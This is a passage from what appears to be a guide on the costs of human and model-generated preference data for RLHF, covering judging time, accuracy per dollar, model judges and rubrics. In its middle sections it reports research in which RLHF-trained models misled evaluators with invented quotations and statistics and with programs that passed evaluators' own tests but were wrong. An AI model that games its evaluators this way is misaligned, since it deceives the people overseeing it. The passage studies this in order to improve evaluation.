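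The team should then estimate the judging time for the responses it expects later, which may be longer than those in the pilot. If annotators favour longer answers, training on their choices will push the model towards writing them. Suppose a judgement takes 30 seconds plus 0.6 seconds for each word in the two responses (invented figures). Judging two 50-word responses takes a minute and a half, and judging two 400-word responses takes eight and a half minutes, while the time a person needs to write her own answer stays the same.

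A high share of ties is another warning sign. If the team discards ties, judging loses its advantage when their share reaches, again, $1 - 1/\rho$, the last column of the table of ratios. For a ratio of 1.5, that is 33%. Annotators in the study by He and colleagues were neutral about harmlessness 43.9% of the time. At that rate, a usable comparison in *WebGPT* would have taken nearly 18 minutes, longer than a demonstration. Nakano and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping ties and training the reward model to give each tied answer a 50% chance of winning. A team that allows slight preferences should also show some pairs to the same people again a few days later to check whether those preferences last.

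The third sign is that annotators solve the task themselves before they judge. In the pilot, an annotator who waits a long time before revealing the responses may be working out her own answer. Others may look at the responses first and then open a calculator or a search engine. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. Nakano and colleagues asked contractors in a survey which shortcuts they had found for doing the task faster.

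If most annotators solve the task first, the team can have them type their answer before the responses appear. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the task takes 8 minutes, typing the answer takes 2, and reading two responses and choosing between them takes 3. A demonstration alone takes 10 minutes and a comparison alone takes 11, but one person can produce both in 13. Annotators may then favour whichever response looks more like their own answer, so the team should have someone else judge a sample of the same pairs.

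## When a quick judgement is wrong

An annotator who chooses a response without working out the answer finishes sooner but is wrong more often. A team therefore needs to know the cost per correct judgement as well as the cost per judgement.

### The cost of a correct judgement

The obvious measure is the cost of a judgement divided by the share that are correct. But someone who tosses a coin is right half the time, so at 51 cents a toss each correct choice would cost about a dollar, and the data would be worthless. The approximation used for relabelling avoids this by valuing a label that is correct with probability $p$ at $(2p-1)^2$. The cost per correct judgement is then

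$$\frac{C_C}{(2p-1)^2}$$

Suppose annotators paid $30 an hour can judge a pair in one minute with 60% accuracy, or in five minutes with 85% accuracy (invented figures). The two options can be compared by how much it costs to get as much information as one certainly correct judgement would give.

| | Quick judgement | Slow judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one judgement | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Value of one judgement | 0.04 | 0.49 |
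| Cost per correct judgement | $12.50 | $5.10 |
| Judgements in 2,000 hours | 120,000 | 24,000 |
| Equivalent number of certainly correct judgements | 4,800 | 11,760 |

The quick judgement costs a fifth as much as the slow one, but about two and a half times as much per correct answer. The slow judgement would still cost less per correct answer if it took 12 minutes.

The formula fails when accuracy is below 50%. Squaring removes the minus sign, so judges who are right 40% of the time appear as useful as judges who are right 60% of the time. But their choices would train the model to prefer the worse response, and buying more of those choices would strengthen that preference.

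### Answers that became more convincing

Accuracy did fall below 50% in one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could write and run tests.

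The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and, for the programs, 10 students who knew Python. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct, because other people had answered the questions without a time limit and written a full set of tests for each program.

Evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the questions, one version learned from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For the programs, the model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because in a pilot the evaluators had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

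| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 57.1%, 41.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 59.2%, 51.8% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 68.7%, 54.3% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, but the share that was correct hardly rose. With 250 questions in each test, the margin of error on accuracy is about 6 points, so 51.8% and 54.3% are indistinguishable from guessing, and 41.5% is worse.

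Lack of effort doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. Evaluators spent an average of 540 seconds on each program from before training and 558 seconds on each one from after it, and they wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. On the questions, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At $30 an hour, the cost of judging a program barely changed, from $4.50 to $4.65. If we take the accuracies at face value, the cost per correct judgement rose from $32 to over $600.

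The evaluators' comments show how this happened. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the tests they wrote. One wrong program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

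Evaluators had three minutes per question, but a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 240 words a minute. They could read perhaps a fifth of it and had to accept much of the argument without checking it. They also judged single outputs, and seeing a rival answer beside the wrong one might have helped them spot some of the errors. Both models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

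When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less. The problem came from rewards that shared the weaknesses of hurried human judgement, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A confident tone

Errors can also be hard to see in a model that has not been trained on flawed judgements. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models instructions that annotators could not see, such as to answer cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 for each type of error.

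Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them when the response sounded assertive. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' judgements are an imperfect standard, since the researchers had designed the experiment.

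Other annotators rated the overall quality of the responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. In a separate test on 900 responses, however, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Training on such ratings could easily make a model sound surer without making it more accurate.

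The usual quality checks would not have caught this problem. The researchers mixed in responses to other prompts, and annotators rated these below the genuine response over 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. Their chance-corrected agreement about factual errors was also respectable, at 0.64.

### Is judging easier than making?

These experiments bear on a wider dispute over whether evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who had worked on the backflip experiment and was by then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that it is easier in many fields. He wanted AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe, while people evaluated the results. This saves human effort only if evaluating the research takes less work than doing it.

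His argument starts from computer science. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check once finished. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean some problems are quick to check but not to solve.

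Leike then gives everyday examples of judging being easier than doing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

The conference's 77% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Leike calls it much higher than the 70% to 80% agreement among OpenAI's labellers, but it falls within that range. Because most submissions are rejected, committees would also often agree by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers (an assumed figure), two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and 77% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.39.

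In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the first step of this argument. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P does not equal NP therefore implies that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but it is little evidence of how often checking is easy in general. Wentworth also gives a task where checking is harder. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

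Factoring large numbers is a more practical example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses it to show that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. One of the replies to Wentworth gives the opposite case. Multiplying two primes is easy, but a judge who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the judge also receives the primes, checking is easy.

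Several other replies make the same point in general terms. In complexity theory, verifying a solution means checking a proof that comes with it. If a program comes with no evidence that it stops, the judge can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops.

That works only if she notices that something is unclear. Wentworth discusses this problem in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which explains where he thinks he differs from Paul Christiano, who was lead author on the backflip paper.

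1. Most of the goods in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have flaws that he would have paid to avoid.
2. He didn't notice the flaws when he bought them, because he didn't know what to look for.
3. Flaws that buyers don't notice don't affect sales, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.
4. People who hand over work to an AI system will likewise get work that is bad in ways they don't know to check.

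One objection is that Wentworth has changed the question. Judging can be difficult and still be easier than making, since a buyer who misses the flaws in a refrigerator would find it far harder to build a better one. Another commenter says he treats the claim that some properties are hard to verify as if it showed that most important ones are. Wentworth answers that one hard-to-verify property is enough to be a problem if safety depends on it.

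Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't detect contamination without laboratory equipment, and responses designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he proposes having a second model point out possible bugs, because confirming a bug is easier than finding one, although it is still hard to confirm that no bugs remain.

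Leike is probably right about effort for most preference data, since judging a response usually takes less time than writing one. But the sudoku analogy fails because a sudoku has complete rules and a finished grid shows everything the checker needs. An annotator comparing two answers to a legal question has no complete rule for which is better, and may not have the evidence behind either.

A contributor to the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that when training selects work that looks promising to a reviewer, it also selects work that fools the reviewer. The incorrect programs that passed their evaluators' tests are an example.

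### Errors that judges share

Collecting more judgements corrects mistakes only if the judges make different mistakes. In the programming task, the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about $0.49^2$, or 0.24, so they were evidently missing many of the same errors.

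Suppose that in a fifth of pairs, the worse response has a hidden error but sounds more confident, so 80% of judges prefer it. On the other pairs, each judge is right 84% of the time.

| Judgements per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Majority right on pairs with a hidden error | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 20% | 71% |
| 3 | 93% | 10% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

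Extra votes raise overall accuracy, but only by improving the ordinary pairs. On the other pairs, they make the wrong choice look more certain. Buying new pairs instead doesn't help, because a fifth of them would have the same problem. The agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it would be 72%, almost the same as the 73% in *WebGPT*.

Xing distinguishes two reasons a comparison can be hard, which are that the responses are close in quality or that the difference between them is hidden. Annotators may split about evenly in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward.

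Quick judgements can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Suppose also that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 52 times, A beats C 52 times and B beats C 70 times. A then has 104 wins in total and B has 118. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by total wins, so it puts B first. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change the ranking.

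### Better judges and better evidence

Experts can see errors that other people miss, but they are not always worth their price. By the approximation, an expert who costs five times as much as a generalist has to provide labels worth five times as much. If the two take equally long and the generalist is right 60% of the time, the expert has to be right at least 72% of the time. If the generalist is right 84% of the time, even a perfect expert is too expensive. The approximation applies only when mistakes are independent. If most generalists choose the wrong response, collecting more of their judgements can't replace an expert's.

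More time helps when the judge can find the answer by looking. The correct answers in the question task came from people without a time limit, so the passages contained what the evaluators needed. But more time does not fully solve the problem. The model behind the 41.5% accuracy had learned from a reward model trained on judgements people made without a time limit.

Sources are useful if the judge can check them quickly. Software could search the passage for each quotation in a response and flag any that are missing, which would have exposed the invented statistics with almost no labour. This search would not have caught genuine quotations taken out of context, which the models also used, so somebody would still have to read the text around each quotation.

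Writing a response is sometimes the best way to judge one. Leike suggests that if running a program is too risky, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. An expert's written answer can also be used as an answer key for judging many responses. Suppose a lawyer at $100 an hour needs an hour to write an answer and ten minutes to judge a pair of responses, while a generalist at $20 an hour needs two minutes to compare a pair with the lawyer's answer (these times are invented). If there are seven or more pairs to judge for the same question, having the lawyer write the answer and the generalist judge the pairs costs less than having the lawyer judge them all.

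| Pairs for one question | Lawyer judges every pair | Lawyer writes an answer, generalist judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 | $101 |
| 7 | $117 | $105 |
| 20 | $333 | $113 |

Writing becomes the cheaper way to get these judgements at the seventh pair, and it also gives the team a demonstration. The method works only if the generalist can tell when a response contradicts the lawyer's answer. It suits questions with a settled answer better than matters of taste.

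A team can test whether annotators miss errors before it buys judgements in bulk. Leike describes making some responses deliberately worse to measure how well people evaluate them. The team could have an expert confirm that 200 responses are correct and insert one factual error into a copy of each. The expert could also make the tone of half the copies more confident, to test for the effect that Hosking and colleagues found. Annotators would then choose between each original and its copy.

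At the speeds for Reddit posts, the 200 judgements would cost about $100, plus the expert's time. Annotators would probably do well on summaries of short posts, because they can check each claim against the post. If annotators prefer the confident copies with errors at least half the time, the team should spend its money on better evidence or better judges before buying more comparisons.

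## Using models to cut the cost of writing or judging

A language model can take over part or all of either job. If it saves a fraction $x$ of the cost of a demonstration and a fraction $y$ of the cost of a comparison, the cost ratio changes from $\rho$ to

$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

If only the writers get help, $y$ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one for drafts. A model that removes 90% of the cost of judging raises the ratio for Reddit summaries from 3.2 to 32. If models do both the writing and the judging, the ratio depends only on the models' fees.

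### Six cents or sixty-seven

At 2023 prices, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that comparing two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person. The model in the estimate was GPT-4, which cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The instructions, post and summaries came to 830 tokens, and the model wrote a 61-token explanation before choosing. It judged each pair twice, with the summaries in both orders:

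$$2\left(830\times\frac{\$0.03}{1000}+61\times\frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right)=\$0.057$$

The human figure comes from Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged an average of about 11 cents per 50 words for classification. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to 67 cents.

At $30 an hour, 67 cents pays for 80 seconds of work. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took 61.5 seconds, so the 67-cent estimate is reasonable for this task. It would be far too low for work that needs more thought per word. A comparison in *WebGPT* took ten minutes, or $5 at the same wage.

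Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up a model as a judge. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours at $60 an hour (invented figures) writing and testing the judge's instructions, for a total of $1,200. If the model saves 45 cents per comparison, the team has to collect about 2,700 comparisons before the model is cheaper.

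Model fees have since fallen. The $0.0011 that Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o to compare mathematics solutions is about a fiftieth of the 2023 estimate. *RubiCap* (2026), a study of image captioning, reports paying $110.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to write grading criteria for 50,000 images, or about a fifth of a cent each. The tasks differ, so these figures don't give an exact rate of decline. Longer output can offset lower prices, and some newer models write much more before they answer. If GPT-4 had written 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61, each comparison would have cost 29 cents, and the price per token would have to fall by a factor of five to offset the extra text.

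At a tenth of a cent each, the team's 20,000 comparisons would cost about $20 instead of $10,260. For short texts, the fee is now so small that the main concern is the quality of the judgements.

### What model judges get wrong

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model, as the judge. It agreed with people's choices between summaries 78% of the time, on pairs where the human annotator had been confident. The researchers then trained one small model on PaLM 2's choices and another on human choices. People preferred the model trained on PaLM 2's choices to a model trained only by SFT 71% of the time, and preferred the one trained on human choices to the SFT model 73% of the time. When people compared the two directly, they preferred each half the time. The results for helpful conversation were similar. In the harmlessness test, people rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained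 on AI feedback, against 76% from the model trained on human feedback.

The reward models trained on AI feedback, however, predicted people's choices less often than those trained on human feedback on all three tasks. They were right 74.2% of the time versus 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% versus 76.0% for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. The lower accuracy may also have mattered less because the models being trained were much smaller than the judge and had a lot left to learn. A judge's mistakes may matter more when the model in training is as capable as the judge.

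Model judges often favour a response because of its position, and smaller models do this more. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces this bias but doubles the cost. Averaging a model's judgments over 16 randomly varied explanations, instead of using one, lowered agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The researchers suspect that the random variation made the explanations worse.

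A model judge's mistakes are not independent. If it favors confident summaries, it will favor them in thousands of pairs, and the new model will learn that preference in training. If the judge's mistakes were independent and 78% were its accuracy, a correct judgement would cost $0.18, compared with $1.11 for a person who is right 84% of the time.

The type of question also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), which built open reward models, relabelled pairs that people had already checked carefully and measured agreement with the original labels.

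| Who relabelled the pairs | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without models | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labelers had also used models and search engines, which gives the combined methods an advantage in this test. The gap between models alone and people alone is less affected, and it is twice as large on subjective questions. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues found models more reliable than non-expert annotators.

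### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If a model is right about most pairs, a team can save money by having people judge only the pairs it gets wrong, but those pairs are hard to find. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find them.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
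3. Where it agrees strongly, they keep GPT-4o's label. Where it disagrees most strongly, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
4. People judge pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the label is doubtful.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the most trusted machine labels. They then repeat the process.

The third step works because a model that has learned a general pattern from thousands of labels often contradicts the few that break it.

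On Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% after people had judged 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had judged 7%. Xu and colleagues report that these results are comparable to labelling every pair by hand. Having people judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly. Without any human labels, five rounds of the procedure left accuracy at about 75%.

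The human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody timed the labeling. The selected pairs are the hard ones, so judging 7% of the pairs could take much more than 7% of the time needed to judge them all. The accuracy figures also look high. Lee and colleagues' reward model for Reddit summaries was trained entirely on human labels and predicted only 79.3% of people's choices, so Xu and colleagues' test pairs were probably easier or had cleaner labels.

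*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a different way to divide the work. The researchers started with MultiPref, a dataset whose pairs had labels from both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on many mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels, then fitted a formula that predicts a mixture's score from the kinds of pairs given human labels. This let them search for a good mixture without training a model on each one. The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and scored higher on the first version of RewardBench than human labels alone.

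Human labels were most useful on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or contained a moderate number of requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label, and very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. Fitting the formula required both human and model labels for every pair, so a team saves money only if it can reuse the formula on new data. The researchers found similar gains on other existing datasets.

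The next table applies both schemes to Reddit summaries, at the human speeds used throughout and the 2023 price for the model.

| Who judges | Cost per comparison | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People | $0.51 | 3.2 |
| People judge 37%, a model judges the rest | $0.23 | 7.2 |
| A model judges all, people also judge 7% | $0.09 | 18 |
| The same, if those 7% take three times as long | $0.16 | 10 |
| A model alone | $0.06 | 29 |

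Under the third row, 20,000 comparisons would cost about $1,860. The team with $60,000 can already afford to have people judge all of them, so it gains little except time. A team that pays lawyers $100 per comparison gains much more. Having them judge 1,000 pairs would cost $100,000, while having them judge only 7% of those would cost $7,000, or $21,000 if those pairs take three times as long.

### A small set of human labels and a large pool

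Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public pairs, over 99% of them containing text written by models, and used a much smaller number of human labels to sort them. In the first stage, people carefully labelled some pairs and a group of models labelled others. For each pair, the models were given up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human labels, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and machine judges sorted the remaining tens of millions without further human work. The final set had 26 million pairs.

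Annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, and Liu and colleagues estimate that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. At $30 an hour, those times would cost $0.08 to $2.50, so either few pairs took the full five minutes or the labour was much cheaper than $30 an hour. Several of the researchers labelled pairs without pay.

The researchers put the number of human-checked pairs at under 500,000, but they produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which comes to only 78,000 to 117,000. The lower range is the safer basis for a budget. At their prices, that many labels would cost about $8,000 to $82,000.

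In first-round tests, adding pairs that only models had filtered raised a reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Notes from a model on what a good response should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and model assistants increased it to 3.2. Checking facts apparently helped more than just having a person read the responses. The machine judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to test fully automatic labelling with the best reasoning models of the time.

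They also give a sample budget of $50,000, with human labels at 50 cents, machine labels at 5 cents and automatic sorting at 1 cent per pair. They allocate $25,000 to 50,000 human labels and the other $25,000 to getting 500,000 machine labels and sorting several million pairs. But the machine labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for sorting. The second half could instead buy 200,000 machine labels for $10,000 and sort 1.5 million pairs for $15,000.

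### Drafts and demonstrations from models

The most direct way to cut the cost of writing is to have a model write the whole demonstration. *RubiCap* puts the cost of captions from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at $517 for 50,000 images, about a cent each, compared with an estimated $5 to $10 per image for commercial human annotation. SFT on such captions teaches the new model to imitate the old ones, including their mistakes. Model-written demonstrations are useful when a better model exists, but a laboratory that already has the best model can't get better demonstrations this way.

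Having a person correct a model's draft is a compromise. CH-Wang and colleagues describe direct editing by experts as demanding and hard to scale, but they did not time it. The earlier savings of 23% and 40% are for people who could use a model as they liked, so they are only a rough guide to how long it takes to correct a draft somebody else requested. A team should time editing as a third job in its pilot.

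The main risk is that the writer approves a draft without reading it properly. If the draft comes from the model in training, such a demonstration may be worthless. Averaged over the responses $y$ that a model $\pi$ would write to a prompt $x$, the change that SFT makes to the model is initially zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=0$$

Here $\nabla$ is the direction in which training would move the model's parameters. The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. If a writer accepts every draft, the model learns nothing on average, and the team still pays for her time. If she accepts only good drafts, the model learns from her judgement instead of her writing.

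A team can find out which is happening by adding an error to some drafts. If it adds errors to 50 of 1,000 drafts, it can estimate the share that writers correct, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Before training, it should remove any added errors that the writers missed.

Some writers use models secretly. 凤凰网 reports that data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise. One retail specialist was hired to write problems that a model would fail. The time she was allowed per task was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the company's monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to make her problem harder for them, then had a third make the text sound less like a chatbot's. A developer that cuts the time for writing may therefore pay an expert's wage for text a model could have produced for a few cents.

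### Comments instead of rewriting

Scheurer and colleagues found that writing a critique took almost as long as writing a summary. Critiques are therefore worth collecting only if each one improves the model more than a demonstration would, or if it can be used for several responses.

To get more training data from each annotator, CH-Wang and colleagues ask annotators to highlight what they like and dislike in two responses, tick reasons from a list and choose the better response. The model that wrote the responses then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each new version should be slightly better than the one before it, so the two form a training pair.

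This took 455 seconds per item, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, probably because most of the time goes into reading. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per response, so each item yields 10.4 pairs: 4.7 from each of the two responses and one from the choice. At $30 an hour, a pair costs 36 cents instead of $3.49. In 2,000 hours, the team could collect about 165,000 pairs this way, compared with 17,000 from plain choices.

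The pairs are not worth ten times as much, though. The researchers trained models on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. They report Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original response and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
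| A sample of the stepwise rewrites | 277 | 1620 |
| All the stepwise rewrites | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the last model would beat the first about 73% of the time. Training on 277 pairs produced almost all of that gain, so it came from the kind of pair rather than the number. A rewrite fixes specific faults, whereas two separate responses often have different strengths. The experiment was small and used an 8-billion-parameter model, and CH-Wang and colleagues say they do not know whether the method would improve the best current models. Standard DPO sometimes failed badly on the stepwise pairs, so they used a variant. Double-labelling would also be difficult, because annotators almost never marked exactly the same passages.

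*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reuse each hint a person writes. The researchers were training an AI agent based on Llama 3.1 to look things up in databases and use office software. A person watched the agent work, described a type of mistake and wrote a hint for avoiding it. A script or another model then found every case of that mistake. The agent produced a better action in each case when the hint was in its instructions, and the researchers trained it to act the same way without the hint.

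The method works only if the agent can do the task once somebody explains how. The agent solved 17.2% of the office tasks when given only descriptions of its tools, and 89.1% when given advice and examples as well. If a hint and its script took two hours to write and they corrected 300 mistakes (invented figures), each corrected action would cost 20 cents of labour, much less than the $1.63 for a handwritten Reddit summary.

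### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading responses to a prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is one of $K$ criteria, $s$ is the score that the response $y$ gets on it, and $w_k$ is its weight. A model usually does the scoring, and reinforcement learning uses the total as the reward.

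For the cannonball question, an annotator might give 3 points for saying that the pumpkin breaks apart and 1 for a correct reason, and take away 2 for a false claim and 1 for saying that nobody can know. The short handwritten answer gets 4 points and the one about a magnetic pumpkin gets −2. InstructGPT's answer is harder to score. It loses a point for hedging but also mentions complete destruction as one possibility. It gets 2 points if the grader counts that as breaking apart and −1 if not, so the annotator should have worded the first criterion more carefully.

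*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) lists four requirements for a good rubric. The rubric should reflect expert knowledge, cover the main qualities and common errors, give more weight to what matters most, and consist of items that a grader can apply without specialist knowledge. The last requirement saves money because an expert works only once on each prompt, and a cheap grader can then handle any number of responses. In *RubiCap*, an open model with 7 billion parameters did all the grading of image captions during training.

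Models can write rubrics for almost nothing. *R2-Write* (2026), a study of long-form writing, reports costs of $81 for all the rubrics in its training data and $52 for a model judge. Rubrics that people check cost far more. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, models drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds, which took about 150 hours. The test has at least 30 tasks, so the average was at most five hours per rubric, or $150 at $30 an hour.

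The work described by 凤凰网 takes about as long. The retail specialist spent three and a half to eight hours per task on problems that models still fail, and laboratories want rubrics for such problems. At $45 an hour, the lowest rate in a copywriting advertisement mentioned in the article, a task would cost between $158 and $360. That may cover more than the rubric, since the worker also has to find a problem the model fails, which can be the hardest part.

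A rubric repays its cost once it has replaced enough human judging. If a comparison takes a person $t_C$ minutes and covers two responses, a rubric that takes $t_R$ minutes to write pays for itself after

$$n^* = \frac{2\,t_R}{t_C}$$

graded responses, assuming equal wages and free machine grading.

| Task | Human minutes per comparison | Responses that repay a 3.5-hour rubric | Responses that repay an 8-hour rubric |
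|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 1.0 | 410 | 937 |
| Long answers about a document | 7.0 | 61 | 138 |
| *WebGPT* answers | 10 | 42 | 96 |
| *GDPval* tasks | 109 | 4 | 9 |

If a training run generates 16 responses to each prompt on each of five passes, or 80 per prompt, a 3.5-hour rubric pays for itself on every task except the Reddit summaries, where one general set of instructions for all posts would make more sense. Paying 2023 prices for machine grading would raise the figure of 410 to about 460.

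This calculation overstates the savings from rubrics. A model can also grade without a rubric for about the same fee, so not all the money saved on human judges is due to the rubric. To be worth writing, a rubric has to improve the grading. It probably does on the hardest problems, since a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to check whether an answer contains the right figure from the rubric.

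Training also optimizes for the wording of the criteria. A model that earns a point for "gives a reason" may learn to add a reason to everything. Shan and Shao describe this as overfitting to one imperfect statement of what people want, which suggests scoring with several versions of a rubric. The rubrics could also be updated as the model improves, but they warn that the criteria may drift and that errors may reinforce each other. Updating is also more expensive, so *RubiCap* wrote its rubrics only once.

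### What people still have to do

A model can apply a standard cheaply, but somebody has to decide on the standard. An expert who gives accuracy twice the weight of tone is choosing for everyone who will use the model. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what counts as good work in their fields. Some workers write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others write ideal answers that satisfy them.

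People also have to check the model's judgments. If the model agrees with people about 75% of the time, comparing it with human choices on 800 random pairs measures the agreement to within 3 percentage points and costs about $410 at the speeds for Reddit posts. The team should compare the result with how often two people agree. If two people agree 73% of the time, as in *WebGPT*, a model that agrees with people at the same rate matches them about as well as another person would. The model and people can still make different kinds of mistakes, so the team should read a sample of the disagreements.

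The 200 pairs with planted errors, proposed earlier for testing annotators, can also test a model judge, and running them costs about $11 even at 2023 prices. A rubric needs a similar check. For *PPT-Eval*, annotators produced two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, some deliberately incomplete, and the researchers checked whether the rubrics scored them as intended. They corrected the faults they found before using the test.

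People should more often judge subjective questions and questions whose answers depend on facts the model can't look up. In specialist fields, a few hundred expert judgements may show that the model is reliable on some topics and not on others, and the team can then divide the work by topic. The team also has to repeat the check during training, because a judge that did well on the first model's responses may do worse on those of a model that has learned to produce responses it favours. Collecting 800 more human comparisons for this would cost another $410.
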